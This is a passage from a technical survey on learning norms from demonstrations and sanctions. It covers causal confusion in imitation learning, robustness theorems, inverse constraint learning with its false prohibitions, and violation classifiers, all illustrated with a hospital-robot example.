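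De Haan and colleagues propose a repair with two stages. In the first, they train one network to imitate the expert from every subset of the inputs. A mask G contains a 1 for each input the network may use and a 0 for each it may not. The mask changes at random during training. The network receives the mask along with the masked inputs so that it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero. With n inputs there are 2^n masks, and each makes the network follow a different policy.

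In the second stage, the learner chooses a mask by intervention, using either trial runs or expert queries. In a trial run, it draws a mask, completes an episode with it and records the total reward. A linear regression then weights each input by how much higher the reward was when the mask included it. Inputs with higher weights become more likely to appear in the next mask, and after enough episodes the learner keeps the most probable mask. With expert queries, the learner visits a range of states, picks those where the masked policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then favours the masks whose policies agree with the answers.

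The hospital robot has two inputs and so four masks. The table counts correct decisions on arrival.

| Inputs in the mask | Agreement with recorded frames | Correct per 1,000 doorways in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 500 |
| Lamp | 95% | 500 |
| Sensor | 80% | 800 |
| Lamp and sensor | 95% | 500 |

Masks with the sensor average 650 correct decisions and those without it 500, which gives the sensor a weight of +150. The same calculation gives the lamp −150. The search therefore keeps the sensor and drops the lamp, even though the lamp fits the recordings better.

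This works only if the reward in the trial runs counts violations. If the hospital rewarded only prompt deliveries, both policies that use the lamp would enter all 1,000 rooms immediately, while the policy that uses the sensor would enter 500 immediately, so the search would select a policy that uses the lamp. This is a serious difficulty because engineers want a norm model precisely when no reward that counts violations exists. Trial runs would also send the robot into real examinations. Expert queries suit norms better. The hospital could show a porter a doorway with a dark lamp and a positive sensor reading, and ask whether to go in.

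In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost performance. An adversarial method, which trains an imitator until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Giving the imitator the previous action made no significant difference. Expert queries also identified the causes in both tasks. DAgger, the usual method of repeatedly asking an expert about states the learner has reached, needed hundreds of queries for similar results in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

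In all three Atari games, trial runs led to better policies than the confused ones, and in Pong and UpNDown these policies matched one that had never seen the previous action. Expert queries did not help in these games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with an expert is an imperfect guide to the score, which is discouraging for norms, where agreement may be the only guide available.

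Masking also requires each input to represent only one thing. If a single number mixes the lamp with the sensor, no mask can remove one and keep the other. For the games, the researchers first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that were as independent as possible. This compression lowered performance somewhat. To test how much the separation mattered, they mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a fixed random rotation. The score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs, and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

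*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a policy that searches for causes without such a separation. It applies masks directly to the features that an image network extracts, and it outperformed both its ordinary version and training on randomly varied scenes. However, each image has 153,600 features, so the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. People can also point out what matters, as in *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of where the demonstrator looked.

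### Confusion or covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the diagnosis of causal confusion. They agree that policies with access to past actions perform much better on held-out data than in use, but they attribute the gap to ordinary covariate shift, a change in how often the learner meets each kind of input. Feedback makes this shift severe because the policy's actions determine its later inputs. They argue that for a broad class of such problems, a simulator is enough to reduce the gap without further queries to the expert. They also consider existing benchmarks too simple to represent the harder cases of real robotics.

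The brake lamp example supports their view. A simulator would show that the robot always arrives with its lamp dark. The lamp is also dark in the first frame of every recording, so training only on those frames leaves the sensor as the only useful input, and the robot gets 80% of doorways right. This method uses frames that were already in the data and doesn't require anyone to work out which input is a cause.

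Spencer and colleagues' account fits the door signs less well. Simulating the robot's movements would not predict that staff in a new wing put up signs at random. Somebody has to know or guess which relationships will survive the change, which is a question about causes. The two accounts agree on what goes wrong. Spencer and colleagues' remedy probably takes less work when the robot's own behaviour causes the shift, but it is insufficient when the surroundings change independently.

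### Interventions at the start, and hidden causes

Later methods depend less on expert queries or reward feedback. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose the starting state of each demonstration, the one intervention that is nearly always possible. They draw this state at random and let the expert take over. They then mask an observed feature if they find no part of the starting state that affects both the feature and the expert's next few actions.

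In the hospital, this would mean staging visits with and without examinations. The staged examination changes both the sensor reading and the porter's behaviour, so the method keeps the sensor. The lamp is dark at the start of every visit, whether or not an examination is staged, so the method removes it. The door sign is harder to remove, because if staff put up signs for staged examinations as usual, the examination affects both the sign and the porter. The method would mask the signs only if the hospital set them at random, independently of the examinations, because the porters would then ignore them.

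Pfrommer and colleagues designed their method to be cautious. They prove that, with enough demonstrations, it almost never masks a real cause, though it may keep features that are not causes. The proof assumes that the expert reacts within a fixed time and responds only to features derived from the underlying state. In two simulated tasks, the method did far better than plain cloning. At balancing a pole on a cart, it performed nearly as well as a policy for which a person had covered the misleading part of the image. It fell further short with a two-jointed arm, probably because the network had not separated the features cleanly.

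In these cases the learner can see the correlate and the cause. In others, a hidden factor affects both the recorded situation and the recorded action. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish hidden factors that the expert knows about from noise that nobody observes. In their airline pricing example, experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, while fluctuating operating costs affect the recorded prices without the experts' knowledge.

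For the noise they use an instrumental variable, which is something that influences the input but is unrelated to the noise and affects the action only through the input. Suppose a trolley has a faulty wheel that pulls it sideways. Its position s is its earlier position z plus the pull u, and the porter intends to correct by half of s. The pull also adds itself to the recorded steering:

s = z + u, a = 0.5 s + u

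If z and u are independent and vary equally, a simple regression of a on s gives 0.5 + Var(u)/Var(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, twice the intended correction. The present pull doesn't affect the earlier position, z, so z can serve as the instrument. When z increases by 1, s increases by 1 on average and a by 0.5, and the ratio of these changes gives the correct value, 0.5.

Shao and colleagues apply this principle to whole histories. They assume that noise k or more steps apart is independent, and use the history up to k steps ago as the instrument. The policy π must then satisfy

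E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

where h_t is the history up to time t. Their algorithm first learns to predict the present from the older history, then trains the policy on those predictions. It outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks. Both of its main assumptions limit its use for norms. If the noise lasts a long time, k must be large, and the older history predicts little about the present. The noise must also add to the action, which makes sense for a norm about speed or distance but not for the choice between entering a room and staying out.

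If engineers know how the variables influence one another, they can calculate in advance which inputs are safe to use. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a four-legged robot in a windy maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In training, the compass reading predicts the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a policy that uses the compass steers the robot into walls.

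The researchers' method excludes the compass and keeps a short window of the remaining inputs, which makes the calculation manageable for tasks that last thousands of steps. In the larger of two mazes, their best version succeeded in 58.9% of attempts, compared with 55.9% for the expert. Four standard imitation methods with access to the compass all scored 0%, although the same algorithms had performed about equally well with and without it when the wind blew as it had in the demonstrations. The advantage is less clear in the hardest task, a humanoid in a large maze, where the expert succeeded 7% of the time, the best causal methods 8% and plain cloning 5%. The method also takes the causal diagram as given, so the engineers must already know that the compass is untrustworthy, whereas engineers working on a norm model are usually still trying to find out which inputs are untrustworthy.

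### Does robustness require a causal model?

These methods all try to give the learner some knowledge of causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that an agent needs such knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of shifts. An agent copes well when its regret is low, where regret is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and the agent's own. If each correct decision at a doorway earns one point, the robot that follows the signs has a regret of 0.30 per doorway in the new wing, where it decides correctly 50% of the time and would do so 80% of the time using the sensor alone.

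The theorem implies that if an agent has low regret under every shift in a large family, anyone who can observe its choices under all those shifts can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. The errors in that model shrink to zero as the regret does. The proof finds the shifts at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a robot sees only the door signs and decides optimally, with both kinds of error equally bad. Half of the doorways normally have examinations, and the hospital tells the robot what share of the examinations it has cancelled at random. With 90% cancelled, examinations remain at 5% of doorways, so the odds of an examination are 1 to 19. A raised sign multiplies those odds by 19, which makes them even. If the hospital cancels more than 90%, the robot ignores raised signs, and an observer who sees where this change occurs can calculate how strongly the signs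 depend on examinations.

Other shifts reveal the direction of causation. If the hospital announces that it will set the signs at random, the robot should ignore them, but a robot that treated signs as the cause of examinations would keep waiting at them.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it cannot observe, and with random mixtures of those changes. The best policy must depend on the environment, and the theorem can fail in a few finely balanced environments. The original proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment, which excludes the brake lamp because the robot itself switches it on. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction.

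A robot can therefore handle one particular shift without a causal model. If it uses only its sensor, it does as well as possible in the new wing but is less accurate in the old wards than it would be using the signs. Many hospitals would presumably accept the lower accuracy, but low regret in both places requires a way to tell when the signs are reliable.

The agent in the theorem is also told which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, since coping with unannounced shifts is at least as hard and requires at least the same knowledge. A real robot would have to detect for itself that the signs had become meaningless. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) analyses agents that are not told which shift has occurred and observe only their own history, so any knowledge they have of the environment must be in their memory.

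Related theorems concern new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve long sequences of subgoals, and show how to recover the probability P that an action leads to a given state from the agent's choices alone. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of subgoals and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For n = 51, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model.

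In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) obtains a similar result for agents that choose partly at random, using average instead of worst-case performance. He also points out, importantly for norms, that knowing what follows each action is not, in general, enough to determine how features present at the same moment influence one another. A robot could predict the results of all its movements perfectly and still not know whether examinations lead to signs or signs lead to examinations. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

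Training may still not produce a causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* describes a causal discovery problem hidden in certain transfer tasks, such as keeping a classifier accurate when its features or labels become more or less common. Recordings of signs and examinations in one set of wards show how often they occur together, but cannot show which leads to which without further assumptions. Observations from elsewhere can help, even without labels. Suppose the robot knows that another ward has cut examinations from 50% of doorways to 20%. Raised signs should fall from 50% of doorways to 23% if examinations lead to signs, but stay at 50% if signs lead to examinations, because cancelling examinations would then not affect the signs.

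## False prohibitions in constraints inferred from demonstrations

Constraint inference, unlike imitation, learns from the rewarding actions that people don't take. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but there is a lion on it. An agent that sees an expert give up reward by taking the longer route can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, even if it knows nothing about lions.

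People leave many permitted things undone simply because they have no reason to do them. A learner that cannot tell these omissions from obedience will treat them as forbidden too. The spurious correlate is absence from the demonstrations, which forbidden places share with many permitted ones.

### Constraint inference as a game

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe constraint inference as a game. A policy player looks for behaviour that earns a high reward, and a constraint player looks for a cost that penalises what the learner does and the expert does not. Let J(π, f) be the total of a function f that a policy π can expect to collect in one episode. The expert's policy is π_E, the known reward is r, and a candidate constraint c assigns a cost to each action in each situation. The objective is

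min_π J(π_E, r) − J(π, r), subject to max_c [J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)] ≤ 0

In words, the learner wants the most rewarding policy that is at least as safe as the expert under every candidate constraint. Moving the condition into the objective with a weight λ gives

max_c max_{λ≥0} min_π J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

The policy player therefore maximises r − λc, the usual penalised reward with c in place of the predicted violation. One round of the algorithm has two steps:

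1. The policy player trains on r − λc with the current constraint. The weight λ goes up while the policy incurs more cost than the expert, and down, though never below zero, when it incurs less.
2. The constraint player compares all the policies so far with the expert and picks the c that makes the average gap J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) as large as possible. A regularisation term keeps c from changing too abruptly between rounds.

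After the last round, the algorithm keeps the constraint that does best on validation data. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that gets as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more often. The theorem covers behaviour on the demonstrated task, but not whether the constraint is correct in situations that never arise in that task.

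### How an unvisited room becomes a forbidden room

Suppose the hospital's porters take medicines from the pharmacy to a ward, and the reward depends only on speed. The shortest route, through a treatment room with an examination under way, earns 10 points. The corridor earns 8, and a detour through the linen store earns 6. The porters always take the corridor. Nothing forbids the detour, but it is slower than the corridor.

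If the policy player always chooses the best route, it goes through the treatment room in the first round, and the constraint player puts a cost of 1 on that room. Once λ exceeds 2, the policy player switches to the corridor and matches the porters. The gap is then zero, and the linen store correctly still has no cost.

Training often includes entropy regularisation, a bonus for varied behaviour that keeps the policy partly random. Suppose the policy takes each route with a probability proportional to e^(points/2). With the treatment room closed off, it takes the corridor 73% of the time and the linen store 27%. The porters never enter the linen store, so the constraint player can widen the gap from 0 to 0.27 by forbidding it as well. Kim and colleagues point out that such a learner has some chance of entering any place it can reach, which gives the constraint player an incentive to forbid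 every place the expert did not visit.

This false prohibition does no harm on the medicine round, and a test on that round would not reveal it. It matters when the hospital asks the robot to fetch sheets, because the norm model then raises a false alarm at the door of the linen store.

Even a learner without any randomness faces ties, because constraints that differ only in places nobody enters fit the demonstrations equally well. Researchers have broken these ties in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues describe concurrent work by Lindner and colleagues that deliberately treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the agent only mix demonstrated behaviours. This doesn't require a known reward, but the agent may do very badly on a new task. Anwar and colleagues instead add a term to the training objective that favours forbidding as little as possible.

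The set of constraints the constraint player can choose from also matters. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged ant robot either a speed limit or a slanted boundary it must not cross. They allowed only linear constraints on the robot's velocity or position. After ten rounds on a single task, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006, and the error in the boundary rounded to zero. The constraint player could not express most false prohibitions, because a single straight boundary cannot exclude each unvisited place separately.

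### Ten goals in one maze

A neural network can fence off any place it likes, and Kim and colleagues use more varied demonstrations to keep it from doing so. Their multi-task version gives each task i its own reward, policy and weight, but all tasks share one constraint:

max_c min_{π^1…π^K} max_{λ≥0} Σ_i [J(π_E^i, r^i − λ^i c) − J(π^i, r^i − λ^i c)]

The algorithm is also limited to constraints that give the experts no net penalty in any of the K tasks. Recordings of porters fetching sheets from the linen store would therefore rule out a ban on entering it.

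The researchers tested this in a maze with walls that the ant could walk through at a penalty of one unit per step. All ten tasks started on the left side, and each ended at a different cell in the rightmost column. The learner received expert demonstrations but not the locations of the real walls. From a single task, it learned spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. From the pooled demonstrations for all ten tasks, it approximately recovered the real maze, and its policies matched the experts' reward and violations after one round.

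Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate constraints, one per task, and combined them by average or by maximum, but neither produced a usable map. They do not explain why, though the reason may lie in their training method. They trained the network towards a score of 1 wherever the learner went and −1 wherever the expert went, kept its output between 0 and 1, and drew a wall in each cell whose average score exceeded 0.5.

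Suppose an open cell lies on the expert's path in two of the ten tasks. In each of those two, the learner and the expert each pass through it 100 times. In each of the other eight, the learner strays into it 10 times and the expert never enters it. Eight of the separate constraints then give the cell a score of 1 and two give it 0. The average is 0.8 and the maximum is 1, so both methods mark the cell as a wall. In the pooled data, the cell has 280 visits by learners and 200 by experts, which gives a score of (280 − 200)/480 = 0.17, and the cell stays open. A real wall, which no expert crosses, scores 1 under all three methods. Averaging gives a constraint based on a few stray visits the same weight as one based on hundreds of relevant visits, whereas pooling lets the experts' visits in one task correct the mistakes from another.

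The evidence comes from one maze, and the maps were compared visually. All ten goals were also in the training data, so the experiment did not test any new goals. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) nevertheless adopts the multi-task game to train barrier functions, which keep a controller away from unsafe states.

### When a constraint carries over to new tasks

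Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which an inferred constraint works for new rewards, one geometric and one statistical. Both assume that the environment and the true constraint stay the same.

The geometric condition concerns when demonstrations determine the true constraint, c*, everywhere. Let ρ_π list how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The policy's total cost is then the product ⟨ρ_π, c*⟩, and policies with a cost of exactly zero lie on a flat surface between the safe and the unsafe ones. Two points determine a line and three determine a plane, so enough different experts on this surface determine its direction, which gives c*. For experts 1, 2, 3 and so on, the constraint must satisfy

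⟨ρ_1 − ρ_2, c⟩ = 0, ⟨ρ_2 − ρ_3, c⟩ = 0, …

The condition requires as many optimal experts as there are combinations of situation and action, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'. Each expert must also be able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint, so a porter whose fastest route breaks no rule would not count. The lemma does not account for the fact that every ρ has the same total, so adding a constant to all the entries of c gives another solution. The learner has to exclude such solutions using the fact that each expert's own cost is zero.

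Few applications could meet this condition. If the maze is treated as a 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves in each cell, meeting it would take 400 different experts. Kim and colleagues consider full recovery too strong a goal, since the learned constraint needs to be accurate only where the learner's tasks would reward it for going.

Their statistical condition is accordingly weaker. It assumes that tasks τ come independently from a fixed distribution, and asks how well the observed tasks represent the average gap for each candidate constraint:

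V(c) = E_τ[J(π^τ, c) − J(π_E^τ, c)]

To estimate V(c) to within ε for every candidate at once, with a probability of failure of at most δ, the learner needs

K ≥ O(log(|F_c|/δ) · (2T)²/ε²)

tasks, where |F_c| is the number of candidate constraints and T is the length of an episode. Averaged over new tasks from the same distribution, the resulting policy then exceeds the expert's violations by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T and falls short of the expert's reward by at most 2εT. The term ε̄ measures how far the constraint player still is from its best choice, and it shrinks with more rounds.

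If costs run from 0 to 1 and ε is the error per time step, T cancels and the requirement becomes K = 2 ln(2|F_c|/δ)/ε². With 1,000 candidate constraints, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,100 tasks. The maze needed only ten, presumably because its tasks covered most of the open cells, which a worst-case bound cannot assume. The guarantee also depends on the distribution the tasks are drawn from. If no porter's errand ever led to the new wing, the learner could wrongly infer that the whole wing is prohibited, even after thousands of errands.

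### New dynamics and the choice of reward class

A constraint may also have to work where actions have different effects, for example in a robot with a heavier body or a building with different connecting doors. The clearest theory on this, in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023), addresses a related problem in which the constraints are known and the learner has to infer the reward.

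Many rewards explain the same behaviour. One source of this ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

Here η is any function of the situation, s′ is the next situation and γ discounts later rewards. Under the original dynamics, the added terms cancel along every path except for a fixed amount at the start, so they do not affect which behaviour is best. If the same action starts to lead to a different situation, E[η(s′)] changes and the terms no longer cancel. Two rewards that were indistinguishable in the demonstrations can then make different behaviour optimal.

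An active constraint adds to the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions, in which the expert may choose the second at most 75% of the time. The rewards are 0 and 2, and the expert, who has an entropy bonus, chooses the second action as often as allowed. Any advantage of about 1.1 or more for that action would produce the same behaviour. Without the limit, the expert would still choose it 75% of the time if its advantage were 1.1, but 88% if it were 2 and almost 100% if it were 20.

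Their theorem shows that, for learners with entropy bonuses or similar regularisation, a learned reward transfers to all small changes in the dynamics and to all constraint limits if and only if it equals the expert's reward up to a constant. If the reward class is unrestricted, so that each combination of situation and action can have any number as its reward, demonstrations in one environment never achieve this when there is more than one situation.

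The theorem does not cover learned constraints, but they probably have the same problem. The agent acts on r − λc, so even a learner that knows r has to infer the penalty λc from behaviour that many different penalties would explain.

Restricting the class helps because it can exclude the alternatives. Suppose every candidate reward is a weighted sum of known features, collected in a matrix Φ, and let Ξ collect all the shaping terms and constraint costs. The expert's reward is then the only solution if

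rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

which means that no reward in the class, apart from zero, can be built from shaping terms and constraint costs. The researchers checked this in a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. One reward class had features only for the 20 cells on the edge and met the condition, while the other had a feature for every cell and did not. After the researchers removed the constraints, the policy from the smaller class was practically optimal, and the one from the larger class lost 0.0017. Learners that had ignored the constraints during training lost 0.29 and 0.59. In this grid, then, the larger class did little harm compared with the mistake of leaving the constraints out. The test varied only the constraint limits and used perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour, so it says little about new dynamics or small datasets.

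For the hospital, a restricted class might include only constraints based on whether an examination is under way and whether the sign is up. The learner could then no longer ban the linen store itself, but it could still confuse the sign with the examination. If the engineers left out the examination by mistake, the sign would be the best explanation available, so a restriction only works if the class contains the real cause.

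Demonstrations under different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity that a single environment leaves. As few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough, according to earlier work described in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method for choosing environments first cycles through all those available to estimate the reward roughly, then requests each further demonstration where it would add the most information about poorly determined parts of the reward. After n rounds, the loss from transfer shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and in experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors. A hospital could do something similar by closing a corridor for a day and watching which way the porters go. The method requires known reward features and nearly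 optimal experts. The theory is about rewards, so its use for constraints is still a conjecture.

### Moving a constraint to another robot

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues ran an early test of whether a learned constraint transfers to other robots. They trained a simulated ant that had to stay out of the area behind a line, although walking backwards was easier than walking forwards. They then gave the learned constraint to an ant with two of its four legs disabled and to a simple point-like robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Both reached expert-level performance.

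One of the comparison methods, an adaptation of adversarial imitation, did equally well on the original ant, but with its constraint the new robots earned even less reward than an agent that had never learned any constraint. They committed no violations because the constraint forbade too much. Neither performance on the original task nor the violation count revealed the problem, so a transfer test has to measure task reward too.

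The test was fairly easy because the forbidden region was the same for all the robots. The researchers also had to retrain the constraint on position alone for the point robot, because the ant's other measurements did not apply to that robot. Using only position removed most of the features that could have become spurious correlates.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) tested a simulated robot that had to carry a bar on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. With new objects on the tray, success rates fell drastically for the method of Anwar and colleagues and for two others. Jang and colleagues attribute this to parts of the original task becoming mixed into the constraint. Their own method first explains as much of the demonstrated behaviour as possible by a task reward, and treats only the remainder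 as the constraint. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials with new objects, and it also worked on a real robot arm that learned with a bar and then carried a T-shaped object. The designers still had to choose by hand which features could belong to the task. *ILCL* (2025), which learns rules about the order of events, similarly tests its learned constraints by training new policies under them in randomly generated environments.

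### Learning constraints without unsafe data

Many of these methods find out what is forbidden by letting a learner try it, at least in a simulator, or by using recordings of behaviour that may include violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace these violations with imagined ones. Their method has four steps:

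1. Train a model of the dynamics on the demonstrations, all of which are safe.
2. Start from a demonstrated situation, alter the expert's next 24 actions at random, and let the model predict the result.
3. Compare the predicted reward, including an estimate of what would follow, with that of the expert's own actions. Keep only the altered sequences that would have earned more.
4. Train the constraint to give these sequences a high average cost.

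The third step is based on the idea that an optimal expert would have taken any better option that was allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every sequence that earns more than the expert's must break the constraint at some point. In the hospital, the route through the treatment room earns 10 points and the corridor earns 8, so the method marks the treatment room route as a violation. The route through the linen store earns only 6, so the method discards it instead of marking it as a violation. This avoids the error that a partly random learner causes in the game. But the method doesn't mark the discarded route as permitted either, so the network's output for it is a guess.

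The second half of the training objective uses the demonstrations themselves. It is based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at any well-behaved constrained optimum. Here they require the constraint to permit every demonstrated situation and to be at its limit wherever the expert could have gained by a small change but did not make it.

The researchers compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset, on five simulated robots with hidden constraints. The new method learned its constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also received 200,000 steps of worse behaviour that could include violations. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps, then the share of those 200,000 steps that the true constraint permits and the share that the new method's learned constraint permits.

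| Robot and hidden constraint | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, new method | Truly permitted | Permitted by learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

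Violations fell by between 34.6% and 96.8%. The smallest reduction, on HalfCheetah, could be due to chance, since results varied widely across the ten runs. Task reward rose on two of the robots and fell on the other three.

The last two columns show that false prohibitions remain. On all five robots, the learned constraint permits less than the true one. On Hopper, at least 21 of every 100 steps are false alarms, and there may be more if the learned constraint also permits some violations.

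The problem was far worse without the conditions on the demonstrations. A constraint trained only on the imagined violations rejected all 200,000 steps on all five robots, even though it was the best on average at ranking violations above permitted behaviour. On Walker and HalfCheetah it led to no violations but almost no reward. A constraint trained only on the demonstrations was too permissive on four of the five robots. Evidently the imagined violations help the network rank situations, and the expert data help set the threshold for what counts as a violation.

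Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint from safe data alone, but they trained the final policies on the larger dataset as well, after using the constraint to filter out steps it classed as unsafe. They did this to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair. A hospital with only safe recordings would still need another way to train its robot.

The method also relies on an accurate task reward. Replacing the true reward with a learned approximation raised violations on HalfCheetah from 54.3 to 133.5. Violations fell to 51.1 when the approximation was also trained to match how the true reward changes with small changes in behaviour, but this extra training used the true reward.

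Anything people care about that is missing from the reward can therefore look like a rule. If the porters avoid a faster route up a ramp because their trolleys are heavy, but the reward counts only time, the ramp will look forbidden. Observing more errands would not correct this mistake, because the porters would avoid the ramp on all of them. Correcting it would take a different kind of evidence, such as whether anyone objects when a colleague without a trolley walks up the ramp.

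## Classifiers trained on sanctions and labelled violations

A violation classifier learns from examples that somebody has already marked with a reprimand, a penalty or a label, whereas constraint inference has to guess what people consider forbidden from the detours they take. The mark shows that something was wrong, but usually not which part of the scene or sentence made it wrong.

### A comic strip with built-in labels

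One early source of labels was *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip about two boys. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) describes classifiers trained on 1,387 sentences from the strip. Nobody had to judge each sentence, because whatever Goofus did was labelled unacceptable and whatever Gallant did was labelled acceptable.

This labelling makes the character's name a perfect predictor of the label. A classifier could have scored 100% by learning only that "Goofus" means "wrong", so the researchers replaced both names with pronouns. Their best classifier then judged about 90% of test sentences from the strip correctly. Without further training, it was less accurate on two other, quite different collections of text. Some of the drop probably comes from quirks of the strip that the classifier had mistaken for signs of good or bad conduct, though the other texts may also have been harder to judge.

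The wording of a description can also mislead such a classifier. In 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues used it to guide agents in three small text games. Crowd workers described each possible action in their own words, and the researchers kept three descriptions per action. On average, the classifier scored making fun of others as more acceptable than unacceptable (0.324 against 0.202), and did the same for shooting bank robbers (0.324 against 0.289), but it scored walking south as more unacceptable than acceptable (0.365 against 0.279). In the game about the robbery, agents trained with two of the three sets of descriptions strongly preferred acceptable actions. With the third set, which differed only in wording, the classifier labelled some actions the opposite way, and the agent learned a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable actions.

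Pictures may bring back the correlate that the pronouns removed. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) published a version of the corpus with 819 illustrations. They again replaced the names in the text but mention no attempt to disguise the boys in the pictures, where readers can recognise a recurring character by his looks. A classifier that saw only the pictures was right 72.3% of the time, one that saw only the matching text 72.9%, and one that saw both 76.8%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 59%. A classifier that could reliably tell the boys apart would have scored close to 100%, so the picture-only classifier evidently could not, but its accuracy may still depend partly on their appearance. Testing it on the same scenes redrawn with the two boys exchanged would show whether it does.

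Al Nahian and colleagues ruled out tone as the main cue in the text. A ready-made sentiment classifier matched only 62.5% of the labels in the full set of sentences, while BERT matched 94%. It is unclear why BERT did so much better here than on the text that accompanied the pictures, since it had only 177 more training sentences (832 instead of 655).

### Predicting public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) replaced labels with punishments that agents gave one another. In one of their two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. The group does best if everyone plants the same colour, but the agents prefer different colours, and each would rather eat than plant. An agent can zap a nearby agent, which freezes the target for 25 steps.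 If the target is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points.

All agents receive a record of every opportunity an agent had to zap and whether that agent took it. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts from a single image whether a zap will follow. The agent then receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts a zap, and a penalty for zapping when the classifier does not.

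A single image can be enough because the game colours each agent by its latest action. An agent that plants a red berry turns red, and one that eats may turn grey. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to disapproving of a child with chocolate all over its face without having seen it steal the cookie. Like the brake lamp, the colour is only a trace of the conduct. The classifiers soon predicted zaps accurately, and the researchers suggest they had learned something simple, such as zapping "agents of a particular color" or zapping any agent that might compete for a visible berry.

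The second suggestion points to a problem with the labels. Agents also zap to remove competitors, so not every zap expresses disapproval, and the record counts every unused opportunity to zap as approval. A hospital that did the same would record that a nurse who was too busy to object approved of the interruption.

These classifiers also influence the behaviour they predict. Each agent earns its bonus by punishing in line with its classifier, so a pattern that happens to appear early can become a rule that the whole group enforces. A spurious correlate can become a silly rule in this way, and it is no longer spurious once the agents enforce it. Some groups settled on blue berries, even though half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green.

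Compliance also changes the training data, because the classifiers get fewer examples of violations as agents stop misbehaving. When Vinitsky and colleagues kept training the classifiers throughout the second game, the group's total reward peaked early and then fell. They could not establish the cause. The classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise behaviour that had disappeared, or they may have learned from stray punishments of cooperative agents. Stopping training at a fixed point avoided the collapse, but a frozen classifier cannot adapt to later changes in the norm.

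### NormGym: fifty arbitrary norms

Those classifiers had tens of millions of steps to learn, whereas a newcomer in NormGym, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, has 200. The newcomer has to learn one of 50 norms, which are arbitrary so that knowledge of familiar customs doesn't help. Twelve norms govern access, for example by forbidding everyone to leave through the left door. Eleven prescribe a procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen require queues of odd shapes, and eleven allocate doors, seats or space, for example by assigning one exit to agents in orange shirts and another to agents in green.

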